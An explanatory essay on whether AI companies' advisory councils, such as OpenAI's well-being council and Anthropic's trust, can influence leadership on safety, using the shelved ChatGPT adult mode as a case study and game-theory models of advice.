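# AI advisory councils: whether they can influence a company's leadership on safety, and what gives them leverage

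## What an AI advisory council is

An AI advisory council is a standing group that advises an AI company's leadership, which may lawfully ignore the advice. Its members may be outsiders, such as psychologists or former officials, or senior people from the company's own staff. "Standing" means that the group continues beyond any one question, so consulting three experts about a single product does not create a council. Such groups now advise AI companies on mental health, national security, the risks of new models and, since September 2026, the release of mathematical results. It is much less clear whether their advice changes what a chief executive does about safety, and what makes the advice hard to ignore.

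An AI advisory council can advise a company's chief executive but cannot overrule her. Suppose she plans to launch a chatbot feature that the council believes will harm teenagers. (OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a dispute with its own advisers over an "adult mode".) The council can tell her so and ask for the test results, which she may refuse to share. Its members can resign, but they cannot postpone the launch or order the engineers to run another test, and a court would not ordinarily make the company follow their advice. She can launch as planned without giving reasons or even replying, unless the council's charter (the document that sets out its task and its rights) requires an answer. If she appointed the council, she may well be free to disband it too. She must, however, obey her board of directors, which can order her to delay the launch if it shares the council's concern.

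Economists who study organisations distinguish formal authority, which is the recognised right to make or block a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over a decision, whoever holds the formal right. In the example, the council has no formal authority, but it could have a good deal of real authority if the chief executive knows little about adolescent psychology and usually follows the psychologists' recommendations.

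A body can also have the legal right to make a decision but too little influence to make it last. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recalls one example. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board exercised its right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. Neither the employees nor the investors had a vote. The episode is good evidence that legal authority can be limited in this way, but poor evidence about safety oversight, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal.

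Leverage is anything that makes ignoring advice worse for the leadership. Suppose delaying a feature would cost the company $10 million, and the chief executive sees a 1 per cent chance that launching it now will do $500 million of damage, which the delay would prevent. Her expected loss from launching now is $5 million, so she launches. If the council persuades her that the chance is really 3 per cent, her expected loss rises to $15 million and she waits. If the council can't persuade her, but its members threaten to resign publicly over the launch and this would cost the company $6 million in lost business, her expected loss is $11 million. She waits, even though her estimate of the product's risk hasn't changed. If the resignations would cost only $3 million, her expected loss would be $8 million and she would still launch.

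### Who decides in a company

The chief executive runs the company from day to day and by default decides what it builds and when it releases it. The board of directors hires her and can overrule or dismiss her. A board committee is a group of directors to whom the board has delegated certain powers, such as those over the accounts or safety. Whoever elects the directors has power over the board. In an ordinary company the shareholders elect them, and a shareholder who alone has enough votes to choose the directors is a controlling shareholder.

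The largest AI companies have changed who holds power at the top of this hierarchy. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns only 26 per cent of the commercial company that sells ChatGPT, but according to Stokel-Walker it can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed its shares in November 2026, the seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Holders of ordinary shares have the other 49.9 per cent. A separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Members of the public who buy Anthropic stock therefore have very little control over the company.

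Even a precise share structure can leave it unclear who makes the decision that matters most for safety. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's arrangements for the board to make the final decision on day-to-day questions, such as whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

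An advisory council sits outside the company's chain of command. It advises a particular person or team, often well below the chief executive. When OpenAI convened its council on well-being, the first session introduced the members to the teams they would advise. Advice given at that level has to go up through management before it reaches anyone who could cancel a launch.

### Four kinds of body

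Companies use words like "advisory", "council", "committee" and "trust" loosely, and bodies with similar names can have very different rights. The table sorts four current examples by what they are entitled to do.

| Kind of body | Who appoints it | Whom it advises | What it can block | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside expert council: OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | OpenAI | OpenAI, on product, research and policy | Nothing | OpenAI |
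| Internal advisory group: OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI, as part of its own organisation | The chief executive or a person he designates | Nothing | OpenAI, by rewriting its own safety framework |
| Board committee: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's board; it also oversees management | The release of a model | The foundation's board, though an agreement with California's attorney general sets out the committee's powers |
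| Outside trust with appointment power: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Anthropic's board and leadership | Some major decisions; it also elects four of seven directors | Several parties acting together |

OpenAI announced the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. It had eight members at launch, from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and the study of how people use computers, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. By June 2026 OpenAI's own page listed six, and the members from Stanford and Oxford were no longer among them. The company promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations, but it kept the power to decide and accepted the blame for bad decisions. "We remain responsible for the decisions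 we make," it wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Six weeks earlier, it had written nearly the same sentence in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), with "accountable" in place of "responsible".

In its announcement, OpenAI gave one example of useful advice, which was about parental controls. Experts helped the company decide which controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager seems to be in distress, and their comments shaped the tone of the messages. Families may be better off as a result. But OpenAI consulted those experts individually and informally before it set up the council, and they advised on how to build a feature the company already wanted. The example doesn't show what happens when advisers would prefer that the company not launch at all.

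An outside council need not belong to the company it advises. In September 2026 OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board, because it wanted help deciding how to release the many results its unreleased model had produced. With OpenAI's agreement, the mathematicians instead set up their own body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, are unpaid. They promise to publish their recommendations and offer them to any AI company whose models matter to mathematics. OpenAI can neither appoint the group nor dissolve it. Like the well-being council, the group cannot block anything, and it acknowledges on its website that it has no decision-making power at any AI company.

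OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks of the company's models and recommends safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that Altman or someone he designates then decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The group is therefore an advisory council in the strict sense, even though its members are insiders and it deals with dangerous capabilities. Its role depends on a framework that OpenAI wrote and has already revised.

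OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a similar name but a different legal position. Its members are directors of the non-profit, and it can halt a release. Because it can stop the chief executive, it is not an advisory council, even if it also gives advice. Paul Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) describes the committee's task as overseeing risk management at OpenAI. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

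The Long-Term Benefit Trust advises Anthropic and also chooses most of its directors. CNA reported on 21 October 2026, when the physicist Christopher Stubbs became a trustee, that the trust advises the company's leadership on major decisions about AI risks and social effects. The leadership is free to ignore this advice, as it is any other, but the chief executive answers to the directors. The prospectus gives the trustees no direct power to dismiss him, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them answerable to the public. Anthropic gave the trust more than an advisory role because it wanted the directors to answer to somebody outside the company.

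The trust's entries in the last two columns of the table are the least certain. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. For *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the pseudonymous writer loops read the company's certificate of incorporation shortly before the share sale. The certificate gave the other shareholders no way to override the trust without its consent. The writer presumed that the trust agreement, then unpublished, would let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

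### Councils with another purpose

Many advisory councils were not created to act as a check on the company. A clear example is Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, which Anthropic (2025) announced on 27 August 2025. Its stated task is to help the company "identify and develop high-impact applications" for the United States and its close allies, in areas from cybersecurity to intelligence analysis. Its members are also meant to deepen Anthropic's partnerships with government and support industry standards for responsible use in national security. The work on standards touches on safety, but the rest is closer to business development, and Anthropic openly described it that way.

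The membership of Anthropic's council suits its task. The eleven founding members include two former senators, a former deputy director of the CIA, a former acting secretary of defence and two former heads of the agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. One of the senators, Jon Tester, chaired the subcommittee that oversaw $800 billion of defence and intelligence spending. Anthropic's biographies of the members don't describe any of them as an AI researcher. Several know a great deal about controlling dangerous technology, and a company could sensibly ask their advice on it, but the announcement gives them no role in reviewing models before release or in deciding whether a model is too dangerous to sell.

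In the same announcement, Anthropic listed its recent government business, including a $200 million agreement with the Department of Defense and Claude models built for national security customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted the council as a way to secure the company's position in a sector with a lot of money to spend. That is an outsider's guess at motive, though it fits what Anthropic wrote.

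Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, sits on this council and is also a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. He helps Anthropic find uses for its models in government while also, as a trustee, helping to choose the directors who could tell the company to hold a model back. Nobody has shown that the two roles have conflicted, but the overlap is a reason to consider what the company appointed each body to do, and not just how distinguished its members are.

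### Where leverage could come from

A council whose task is safety but which cannot block decisions has six possible sources of leverage. Argument can convince the chief executive that launching a product has greater downsides than she thought. Access covers what the company shows the council, how early, and whom the council may question. Without it, the advisers may learn of a problem only after the launch. Publicity and resignation reveal a private disagreement to customers, employees, journalists and regulators, any of whom may then put pressure on the company. A duty to respond requires the company to answer each recommendation in writing, by a deadline, with reasons for any refusal. Independence limits the company's power to choose, pay or silence its advisers, or to dissolve the council, at will. Links to people with formal authority, such as directors or trustees, let the council take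 its objection to someone who can overrule the chief executive.

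## How to tell whether advice changed a decision

A council's influence is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the council's advice. Suppose a company would have launched a feature in March but, because its advisers objected, launches it in June with stricter age checks. The council's influence is the three-month delay and the stricter checks. If the company would have made both changes anyway, the council had no influence, even if the company thanks it for its advice.

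Advice changed a decision if the company would have decided differently without it. Nobody can observe what the company would have done, so any claim that advice worked or failed relies on an estimate. Useful evidence includes plans dated before the council gave its view, and similar decisions on which it gave no view.

### What can be mistaken for influence

The easiest mistake is to count agreement as influence. If the chief executive and the council both want another round of tests, the council has changed nothing unless she would otherwise have wavered. Nor does a council change the decision when it recommends something the engineers are already building, though the company can truthfully announce that it followed the advice. OpenAI's advisers may well have changed the details of its parental controls, but not the decision to build them.

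A company may also take up a suggestion long after hearing it, for a different reason. In March 2025 OpenAI and a laboratory at MIT published a study of heavy ChatGPT users, which gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. According to a New York Times account reposted by the MIT Media Lab, the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI built the feature only months later, apparently because of reports of how badly some users had been affected. If OpenAI would otherwise have responded to those reports with some other measure, the study influenced the choice of remedy but not the decision to act.

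Delays are harder to interpret. A delay counts as influence if the advice caused it, and a three-month delay can be valuable if engineers use it to fix the fault that worried the council. But software launches are often delayed for other reasons, and any delay that follows an objection will look like a result of it.

A council can also change a decision without discussing it, because a product manager who expects the council to object to a feature may never propose it. Measuring this effect requires a comparison with a company that has no council, since even a council that says nothing can deter proposals. An investigator could ask product staff which ideas they dropped and why, or compare the proposals they made before and after the council's creation. Without such evidence, a company could credit its council with preventing products that nobody had wanted to build.

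### Why acceptance rates mislead

If a council makes 20 recommendations in a year and the company adopts 15, the company can report an acceptance rate of 75 per cent. But if the company had already scheduled 12 of those 15 measures before the council recommended them, the council asked for something the company did not intend to do in only eight cases. The company agreed in three of them, so the council's success rate on contested recommendations is 37.5 per cent, half the reported rate.

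A second council might make only ten recommendations, all contrary to the company's plans, and have five accepted. Its 50 per cent acceptance rate would make it look weaker than the first council, although the company accepted more contested recommendations from it, and a larger share of them. The first council could raise its published rate further by recommending more of what management already wants. Management could also raise that rate by consulting the council mainly on questions management has already settled.

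The 37.5 per cent figure is better, but it still doesn't measure influence. The company might have made some of the three changes anyway, because its own staff were asking for them. All three might concern the wording of a notification, while the five refusals include a request to cancel a launch. The figure could also be too low, if the product team scheduled some of the 12 "planned" measures because it expected the council to demand them. Acceptance figures for public advisory bodies need the same caution.

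Even this rough correction requires knowing what the company planned to do before it heard the advice. Outsiders rarely know that, as the best-known dispute between an AI company and its advisory council shows.

### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI was considering whether to provide erotica well before it had a council on well-being. In May 2024, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024) quoted a document in which OpenAI said it was exploring whether it could "responsibly provide" sexual and other explicit material "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, said the company wanted to give people as much control as the law and other people's rights allowed, but was not then trying to create AI pornography.

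On 14 October 2025 OpenAI announced the council. Hours later, Sam Altman promised on X that ChatGPT would start offering erotica to verified adults in December. He gave his staff no warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. The council had met only once by then, so it had had little chance to comment as a body. When critics including the investor Mark Cuban attacked the plan, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the feature to R-rated films (Fortune, 2025).

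OpenAI delayed the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode before the council is known to have objected. In December, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, said the new target was the first quarter of 2026. The company was still testing software that estimates whether a user is under 18, according to WDBO's *ChatGPT's 'adult mode' is expected to debut in 2026*. The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back 'Adult Mode' Rollout* reports that Altman also sent staff a "code red" memo that month, telling them to concentrate on the core ChatGPT product through the first quarter.

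In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on its progress, and the members objected unanimously. They argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot, and that minors would inevitably get around the age checks. One member brought up users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The council had no suicide prevention specialist, as *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* had pointed out when the council launched.

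OpenAI told the council that it would go ahead despite the members' concerns. The Decoder writes that the company had "already told" them so, which leaves it unclear whether this happened before or after the January briefing. If it was before, the members were objecting to a decision OpenAI had already made; otherwise, OpenAI had at least heard them first.

Reported figures supported the council's worry about minors. At one stage the age-prediction system misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults, according to the Journal, and roughly 100 million under-18s were using ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors would have had access to erotic chats. The true number would probably have been lower, because users who say they are under 18 when they sign up get the protections automatically (Panzer, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, 20 January 2026). OpenAI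 said that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

Work on the feature continued after the objection. In February, Android Authority found evidence that a "Naughty chats" option was in development. In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch again. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* reports that a spokesperson said the company wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", such as making the model more intelligent and improving its personality. The spokesperson also said OpenAI still intended to release an adult mode.

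The council's objection became public in mid-March, when the Journal published its investigation. Two summaries of that article agree that OpenAI still meant to launch, but differ on how soon. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*, wrote that OpenAI was hoping to launch in about a month. The Decoder described the March postponement as indefinite and attributed it partly to internal concerns and technical challenges.

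By 26 March, OpenAI had shelved the project indefinitely, according to the Financial Times. A spokesperson confirmed that it was "on hold" with no timetable. The company said that it first wanted long-term research into sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment to AI. On 6 September 2026, the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT was still restricting erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

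OpenAI has publicly confirmed the delay, the hold and its wish for more research. The other claims are less well supported. The unanimous objection, the remark about suicide and the 12 per cent figure all come from the Journal's reporting, and none of the outlets that repeated it names a council member who spoke. The Financial Times relied on unnamed people for its account of what investors and employees thought.

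### What stopped it

The council's objections may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve the feature, but they evidently weren't enough by themselves. In mid-March, some two months after the council objected unanimously, the company was still planning to launch. When it later shelved the feature, it said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" about erotic chats and users' attachment to AI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. That reason was similar to one of the council's two main concerns, emotional dependence. But employees were also warning about compulsive use and about chats displacing real relationships, so OpenAI could have taken the point from them.

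Some headlines make the council's role look better established than it is. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* both mention advisers in their titles, but they describe warnings the Journal had already reported. In *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), Business Today and AFP also summarise the Financial Times article, but they attribute the pressure to employees and investors and don't mention the council.

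A change in business priorities fits the dates better. Altman's memo came before the January briefing, and OpenAI explained the March delay in much the same terms. In the week it shelved adult mode, OpenAI also announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, and described both as "side quests" that distracted it from coding assistants and other productivity tools. These reports mention no council opposition to Sora, yet OpenAI dropped it and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. The comparison is imperfect because Sora used enormous amounts of computing power, while adult mode would have begun with text alone. The new priorities also didn't end adult mode immediately. In the month of Altman's memo, Simo was still promising it for the first quarter.

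Investors had reasons of their own to want the project stopped. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Elon Musk's company xAI had just been through a scandal over sexualised images of real people, including children, made with its Grok chatbot. OpenAI was facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, and was preparing for a possible share sale. The Next Web suggested that the investors' objection may have been decisive, but this is its own interpretation. No report gives the date of the investors' complaints, so the company may already have been giving up the plan when they complained.

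Staff opposition is easier to document than its effect on the decision. One former senior employee told the Financial Times that the issue had contributed to his decision to leave. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, lost her job soon after raising concerns about the plan, according to a Journal report relayed by TechRadar. OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to those concerns and cites an allegation of discrimination, which she calls "absolutely false". If employees quoted the council's warning in their own arguments to management, the council deserves part of the credit for any influence they had, but nobody has reported whether they quoted it.

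The technical problems were serious. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers retrained them on explicit material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. The age checks were still letting minors through. These problems readily explain a delay, but they explain an indefinite hold less well, because OpenAI was publicly defending its age-prediction system and said it was continuing to improve it.

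Age prediction was still unreliable in October 2026. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, sent 982 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. The testers repeatedly signalled that they were teenagers and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the ages but didn't switch the accounts to its teenage mode, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users*. Because the testers were adults posing as teenagers, the test doesn't provide an error rate comparable with the 12 per cent, but it suggests that the council was right to doubt that the checks would keep minors out.

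Bad press is the possible explanation closest in time to the decision, since OpenAI shelved the project within about two weeks of the Journal's article. The most damaging phrase in the coverage came from a council member. If the article was decisive, the council did have influence, though through a leak rather than its private advice to management. But OpenAI had already tolerated months of criticism before the article, and it closed Sora the same week it shelved the project.

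Several of these causes may each have been enough to end the project. If the new priorities and the investors would each have ended it alone, removing either one changes nothing. By a strict comparison, neither had any influence, and neither did the council. In such a case, it is more useful to ask whether the council changed part of the decision. It might, for example, have brought the shelving forward or persuaded OpenAI to make research on emotional attachment a condition of trying again. The second is plausible given the council's warnings, but no report connects them to that condition.

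On this evidence, the council probably didn't stop adult mode by persuading OpenAI's leadership. Changed priorities and nervous investors are the likelier explanation, though the council may have added to the pressure once its views became public. This judgement depends heavily on the order of events and on anonymous accounts, and a few internal documents could overturn it.

### The rest of the council's record

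The council has also worked on at least one feature that OpenAI was willing to build. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work*, published on 27 February 2026, said that the company was working closely with council members and a network of physicians on a "trusted contact" feature. It lets an adult name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support. OpenAI had introduced the feature by the middle of the year, according to People Matters' *OpenAI's latest leadership hire isn't an engineer*. The update doesn't say whether the council proposed, improved or simply approved the idea, so it is impossible to tell how much the members changed. It also doesn't mention adult mode, which the council had objected to the month before.

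Two founding members, Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski, were missing from OpenAI's page by June 2026. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists both in the original group. The page includes no explanation. They may have resigned in protest, or left because of other commitments or a conflict of interest, so their absence isn't evidence either way about the adult-mode dispute.

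### Records that would settle the question

OpenAI could probably find out from its own files what stopped adult mode. Each explanation implies a different paper trail.

| If this was decisive | The files should contain |
|---|---|
| The council's objection | A launch plan revised soon after the January briefing, with the council's reasons attached |
| Staff opposition | An internal review that staff concerns prompted, followed by a change of plan |
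| Investors' doubts | Notes of conversations with investors, dated before the decision to shelve |
| Technical failure | Test results that missed a standard OpenAI had set in advance for launch |
| New business priorities | Engineers moved off the project from December onwards, and a single decision covering adult mode and Sora |
| Bad press | A launch still on schedule until the Journal's article, then messages about the coverage |

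Minutes of the council's meetings would be weak evidence on their own. They would show what members said and how managers replied, but managers can reply politely and still ignore the advice completely. Successive drafts of the launch plan would be more informative, especially those from just before and just after the January briefing. If those two drafts were identical, the council's arguments had no immediate effect on the plan. If the later draft added a study of emotional dependence, an investigator would still need to check whether someone else had asked for it first.

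A company could make its council's influence much easier to measure by writing down what it intends to do, and why, before each consultation. It could then compare its later plans with that record. It could also randomly choose which of its smaller product decisions go to the council, and compare how much its plans change with and without advice. With enough decisions, random selection would even out most other differences between the two groups. It would not work for major decisions such as adult mode, because a company makes few of them and would be reckless to leave the council out of half. For those, outsiders have to rely on dated drafts, if the company kept them and is willing to share them.

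## What argument alone can achieve

A council that cannot block a launch, and whose members are not threatening to resign over it, can only give the chief executive reasons. Its reasons will persuade her if she believes that the members know something she doesn't and are reporting it without slanting it. She can be sure that they know more than she does and still suspect a slant. For example, psychologists who have spent their careers treating distressed teenagers probably want more protection for teenagers than she does. When they recommend a long delay, she has to guess how much of that is due to the evidence and how much to their greater caution.

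Game theorists call advice of this kind cheap talk, because giving it requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel (1982), *Strategic Information Transmission*, a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. If the two want different things, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof, but the theorem is correct and they supplied a sound proof.

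### A council that always wants more delay

Suppose a company has to decide how long to delay a chatbot feature. The delay that would suit the chief executive best is between 0 and 10 months, and before she hears the council's advice, she considers every length in that range equally likely to be the best. The council knows which delay would suit her best, but it always wants one month more. For each side, missing its preferred delay by twice as much is four times as bad (economists call this a quadratic loss). As a fraction of the 10-month range, the council's bias, b, is 0.1.

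Exact advice doesn't work here. If the chief executive took the council's figures at face value, the council would say five months, the number it wants, even if it knew four would suit her. She would learn to subtract a month, the council would then say six, and no exact figure would keep its meaning.

Vaguer advice can work. Suppose the council says "short" if the best delay for her is under three months, and "long" otherwise. She responds by picking the middle of the range, which is 1.5 months for "short" and 6.5 for "long". If two months would suit her, the council wants three. Truthfully saying "short" leads to a delay 1.5 months from what the council wants, while "long" would miss by 3.5 months. The council tells the truth because the only exaggeration available is too big. If exactly three months would suit her, the council wants four, which is 2.5 months from either response, so it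 has no preference between the two words. This is why the split comes at 0.3 on the scale instead of halfway.

The same reasoning limits the number of ranges. At every boundary, the delay the council wants must be halfway between the chief executive's two responses. This makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b, or four months in the example. If the shortest range has length x, the total length of N ranges is Nx + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Therefore, x can be positive only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. When b is 0.1, this expression is 0.4 for two ranges and 1.2 for three, so the council can credibly distinguish at most two ranges.

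| Extra delay the council always wants | b | Most ranges it can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| About three days | 0.01 | 7 |
| Two weeks | 0.05 | 3 |
| One month | 0.1 | 2 |
| Two and a half months or more | 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing |

At a bias of 2.5 months, the word "short" loses its meaning. Suppose the chief executive starts out believing that "short" means a delay of under two months, so she chooses one month when the council says "short" and six months when it says "long". The council prefers six months whenever the best delay for her is over one month, so it also says "long" when that delay is between one and two months. She then takes "short" to mean under one month, and the council responds by using it only for delays under half a month. Each correction halves the range that "short" covers, until nothing remains. The council would then say "long" whatever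 it knew, so she learns nothing from hearing it and falls back on her own best guess of five months.

Below that limit, even crude advice is useful. Without any advice, the chief executive would choose five months and typically miss her best delay by 2.9 months (the square root of the average squared error). With the two-word advice from a council that wants one extra month of delay, her typical miss falls to 1.8 months, so the advice keeps most of its benefit despite the modest difference in caution.

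A chief executive learns more from a cautious council's reassurance than from its alarm, because "short" narrows the best delay to a span of three months, while "long" leaves a span of seven. This may apply to OpenAI's adult mode. If the company's leaders expected psychologists to oppose any erotic chatbot, they learned little about the dangers of that particular product from the council's unanimous objection. They would have learned more from the objection of a member who had previously defended such chatbots. This is a guess, since no report describes what the leaders expected.

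The calculation also gives only an upper limit, because every version of the model has another equilibrium in which the chief executive ignores the council and the council, knowing this, says nothing meaningful. The model covers a single conversation about facts she cannot check. Over several years, she could compare the council's warnings with what happened, and its members would have a reputation to protect.

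### Real authority through better information

A chief executive who doubts her advisers' motives may still follow their advice if deciding without it would be worse. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how someone without the right to decide can end up deciding. In its model, a boss must choose among projects that look alike to her, at least one of which would do her serious damage. Her subordinate may find out which is which and recommend one. If she has also learned the facts, she picks the project she prefers. If she hasn't, she approves his recommendation because choosing without information is riskier, even though she knows he may prefer that project for his own reasons.

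A subordinate gets his way when he knows the facts and his superior doesn't. Suppose he has an 80 per cent chance of learning them and she has a 30 per cent chance. His recommendation then prevails 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent of the time, even though he has no vote. If she raises her chance to 70 per cent by studying the matter harder, that figure falls to 24 per cent. This requires their interests to overlap enough that his preferred project is a reasonable bet for her.

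Anything that keeps the boss uninformed increases the subordinate's real authority. Aghion and Tirole give overload as one cause, since a boss who supervises too many people cannot investigate each proposal. Urgency is another. They note that company directors who don't look into the annual report until it arrives usually have to approve it for lack of time.

Unlike this subordinate, who proposes the project himself, an AI company's outside council usually comments on one that a product team has proposed. Overload and urgency therefore tend to help the product team, because a chief executive with no time to investigate will probably approve the launch plan on her desk unless she has a reason not to. In the model, an uninformed boss with no recommendation does nothing, but at a company with a launch date, doing nothing can mean letting the launch go ahead.

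An advisory council gains real authority only where it knows more than both the chief executive and the product team. Psychologists on the council may well have that advantage on how lonely teenagers become attached to a chatbot, but they are unlikely to have it on how often the age checks fail unless the company shows them the test results.

Aghion and Tirole also assume that the subordinate has to work for his knowledge. The more often his boss learns the facts and overrules him, the less he gains from investigating, so he investigates less. A chief executive who second-guesses every recommendation could get worse advice for the same reason, particularly from experts who have other jobs.

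### When the power to intervene weakens advice

A council's arguments can carry less weight if it also has the power to step in when the chief executive ignores them, according to Levit (2020) in *Words Speak Louder without Actions*. Levit models someone who holds private information and can also change the decision afterwards, as a board of directors can. In the model, the chief executive chooses the size of a project and tends to make it too big.

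Suppose the best size lies anywhere between zero and $100 million and only the board knows it. The chief executive always wants $20 million more than the best size, a bias of 0.2 of the range. This is below the 0.25 limit, so a board that can only talk still conveys some information.

Now the board can cut the project after the chief executive has chosen its size. Cutting takes time and attention, and this burden grows with the square of the cut. If the board considers the burden of a cut as bad as an error of the same size, it removes half of any excess and tolerates the rest. The chief executive can exploit this by proposing more than she wants. If she believed the best size was $40 million, she would want $60 million, so she would propose $80 million. The board would cut $20 million, half of the excess, and leave her with the $60 million she wanted.

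She now behaves as though her bias were $40 million. The board has a stronger reason to understate the best size, and she has a stronger reason to disbelieve the board. The effective bias of 0.4 is well above the limit, so the board's power to cut has left it unable to inform or persuade her by talking.

The outcome depends on whom the intervention hurts. *When Words Speak Louder Without Actions* (Levit 2017), an earlier version of the article, gives a formula for the quadratic case. Let δ be the harm to the board from intervening and τ the harm to the chief executive from being overruled, both relative to the loss from a project of the wrong size. She then behaves as if her bias were b(1 + δ)/(δ + τ/δ), which is greater than b whenever δ is greater than τ. In the example δ was 1 and τ was 0. If τ were 4, because a public reversal would badly embarrass her, her effective bias would fall from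 $20 million to $8 million. The board could then credibly distinguish three ranges instead of two, so its power to intervene would strengthen its advice.

Levit describes a second way in which power can weaken advice. If a chief executive expects the board to intervene only when a project is truly disastrous, she can ignore a warning and propose the big project anyway. She can take the board's inaction as a sign that the warning was exaggerated, and if the board does intervene, it saves her from the worst of her mistake.

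The board can end up worse off if it has the power to intervene. Levit (2019) says in *Words Speak Louder Without Actions*, a summary for readers interested in corporate governance, that this is most likely when intervening is easy for the board or the conflict of interest is severe. The 2017 version includes an exception. If being overruled harms the chief executive at all, the board's advice becomes more effective when intervening is easy enough.

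These results depend on several assumptions. The board's information must matter to the chief executive, and she must be unable to check it. She chooses first, and the board can then adjust her choice by any amount, doing whatever suits it at that moment. If the board could commit in advance to correcting every excess in full, and being overruled left her worse off, she would have no reason to overshoot and would act as though she had no bias. When comparing the two situations, Levit also assumes that all project sizes are equally likely, though he says the main result doesn't require this.

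The power to make graded cuts also differs from a plain veto, and Levit attributes the overshooting to that flexibility. A body that can only approve or block a release can't be bargained down in the same way. But he reports that an earlier version of his model, with only two possible actions, could still produce the harmful effect. His theorem shows what can happen, and it gives little reason to keep a safety council powerless. It gives more reason to make any power hard to exploit, for example by deciding in advance when the body that holds it must act.

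### How far people move towards advice

Crawford, Sobel and Levit assume that people interpret advice perfectly. Psychologists have tested how people use it. In the usual experiment, a participant estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise her own. The weight of advice is how far she moves toward the adviser's estimate, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If she first says 100 kilometres, the adviser says 200 and she settles on 130, the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely.

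Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) found that people estimating the dates of historical events gave their own opinions more weight than an adviser's. Yaniv and Kleinberger called this egocentric discounting. A common explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. They also argued that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, because people give more weight to the danger of bad advice than to the benefit of good advice. If chief executives react the same way, a council could lose more credibility from a false alarm than it would gain from a correct warning.

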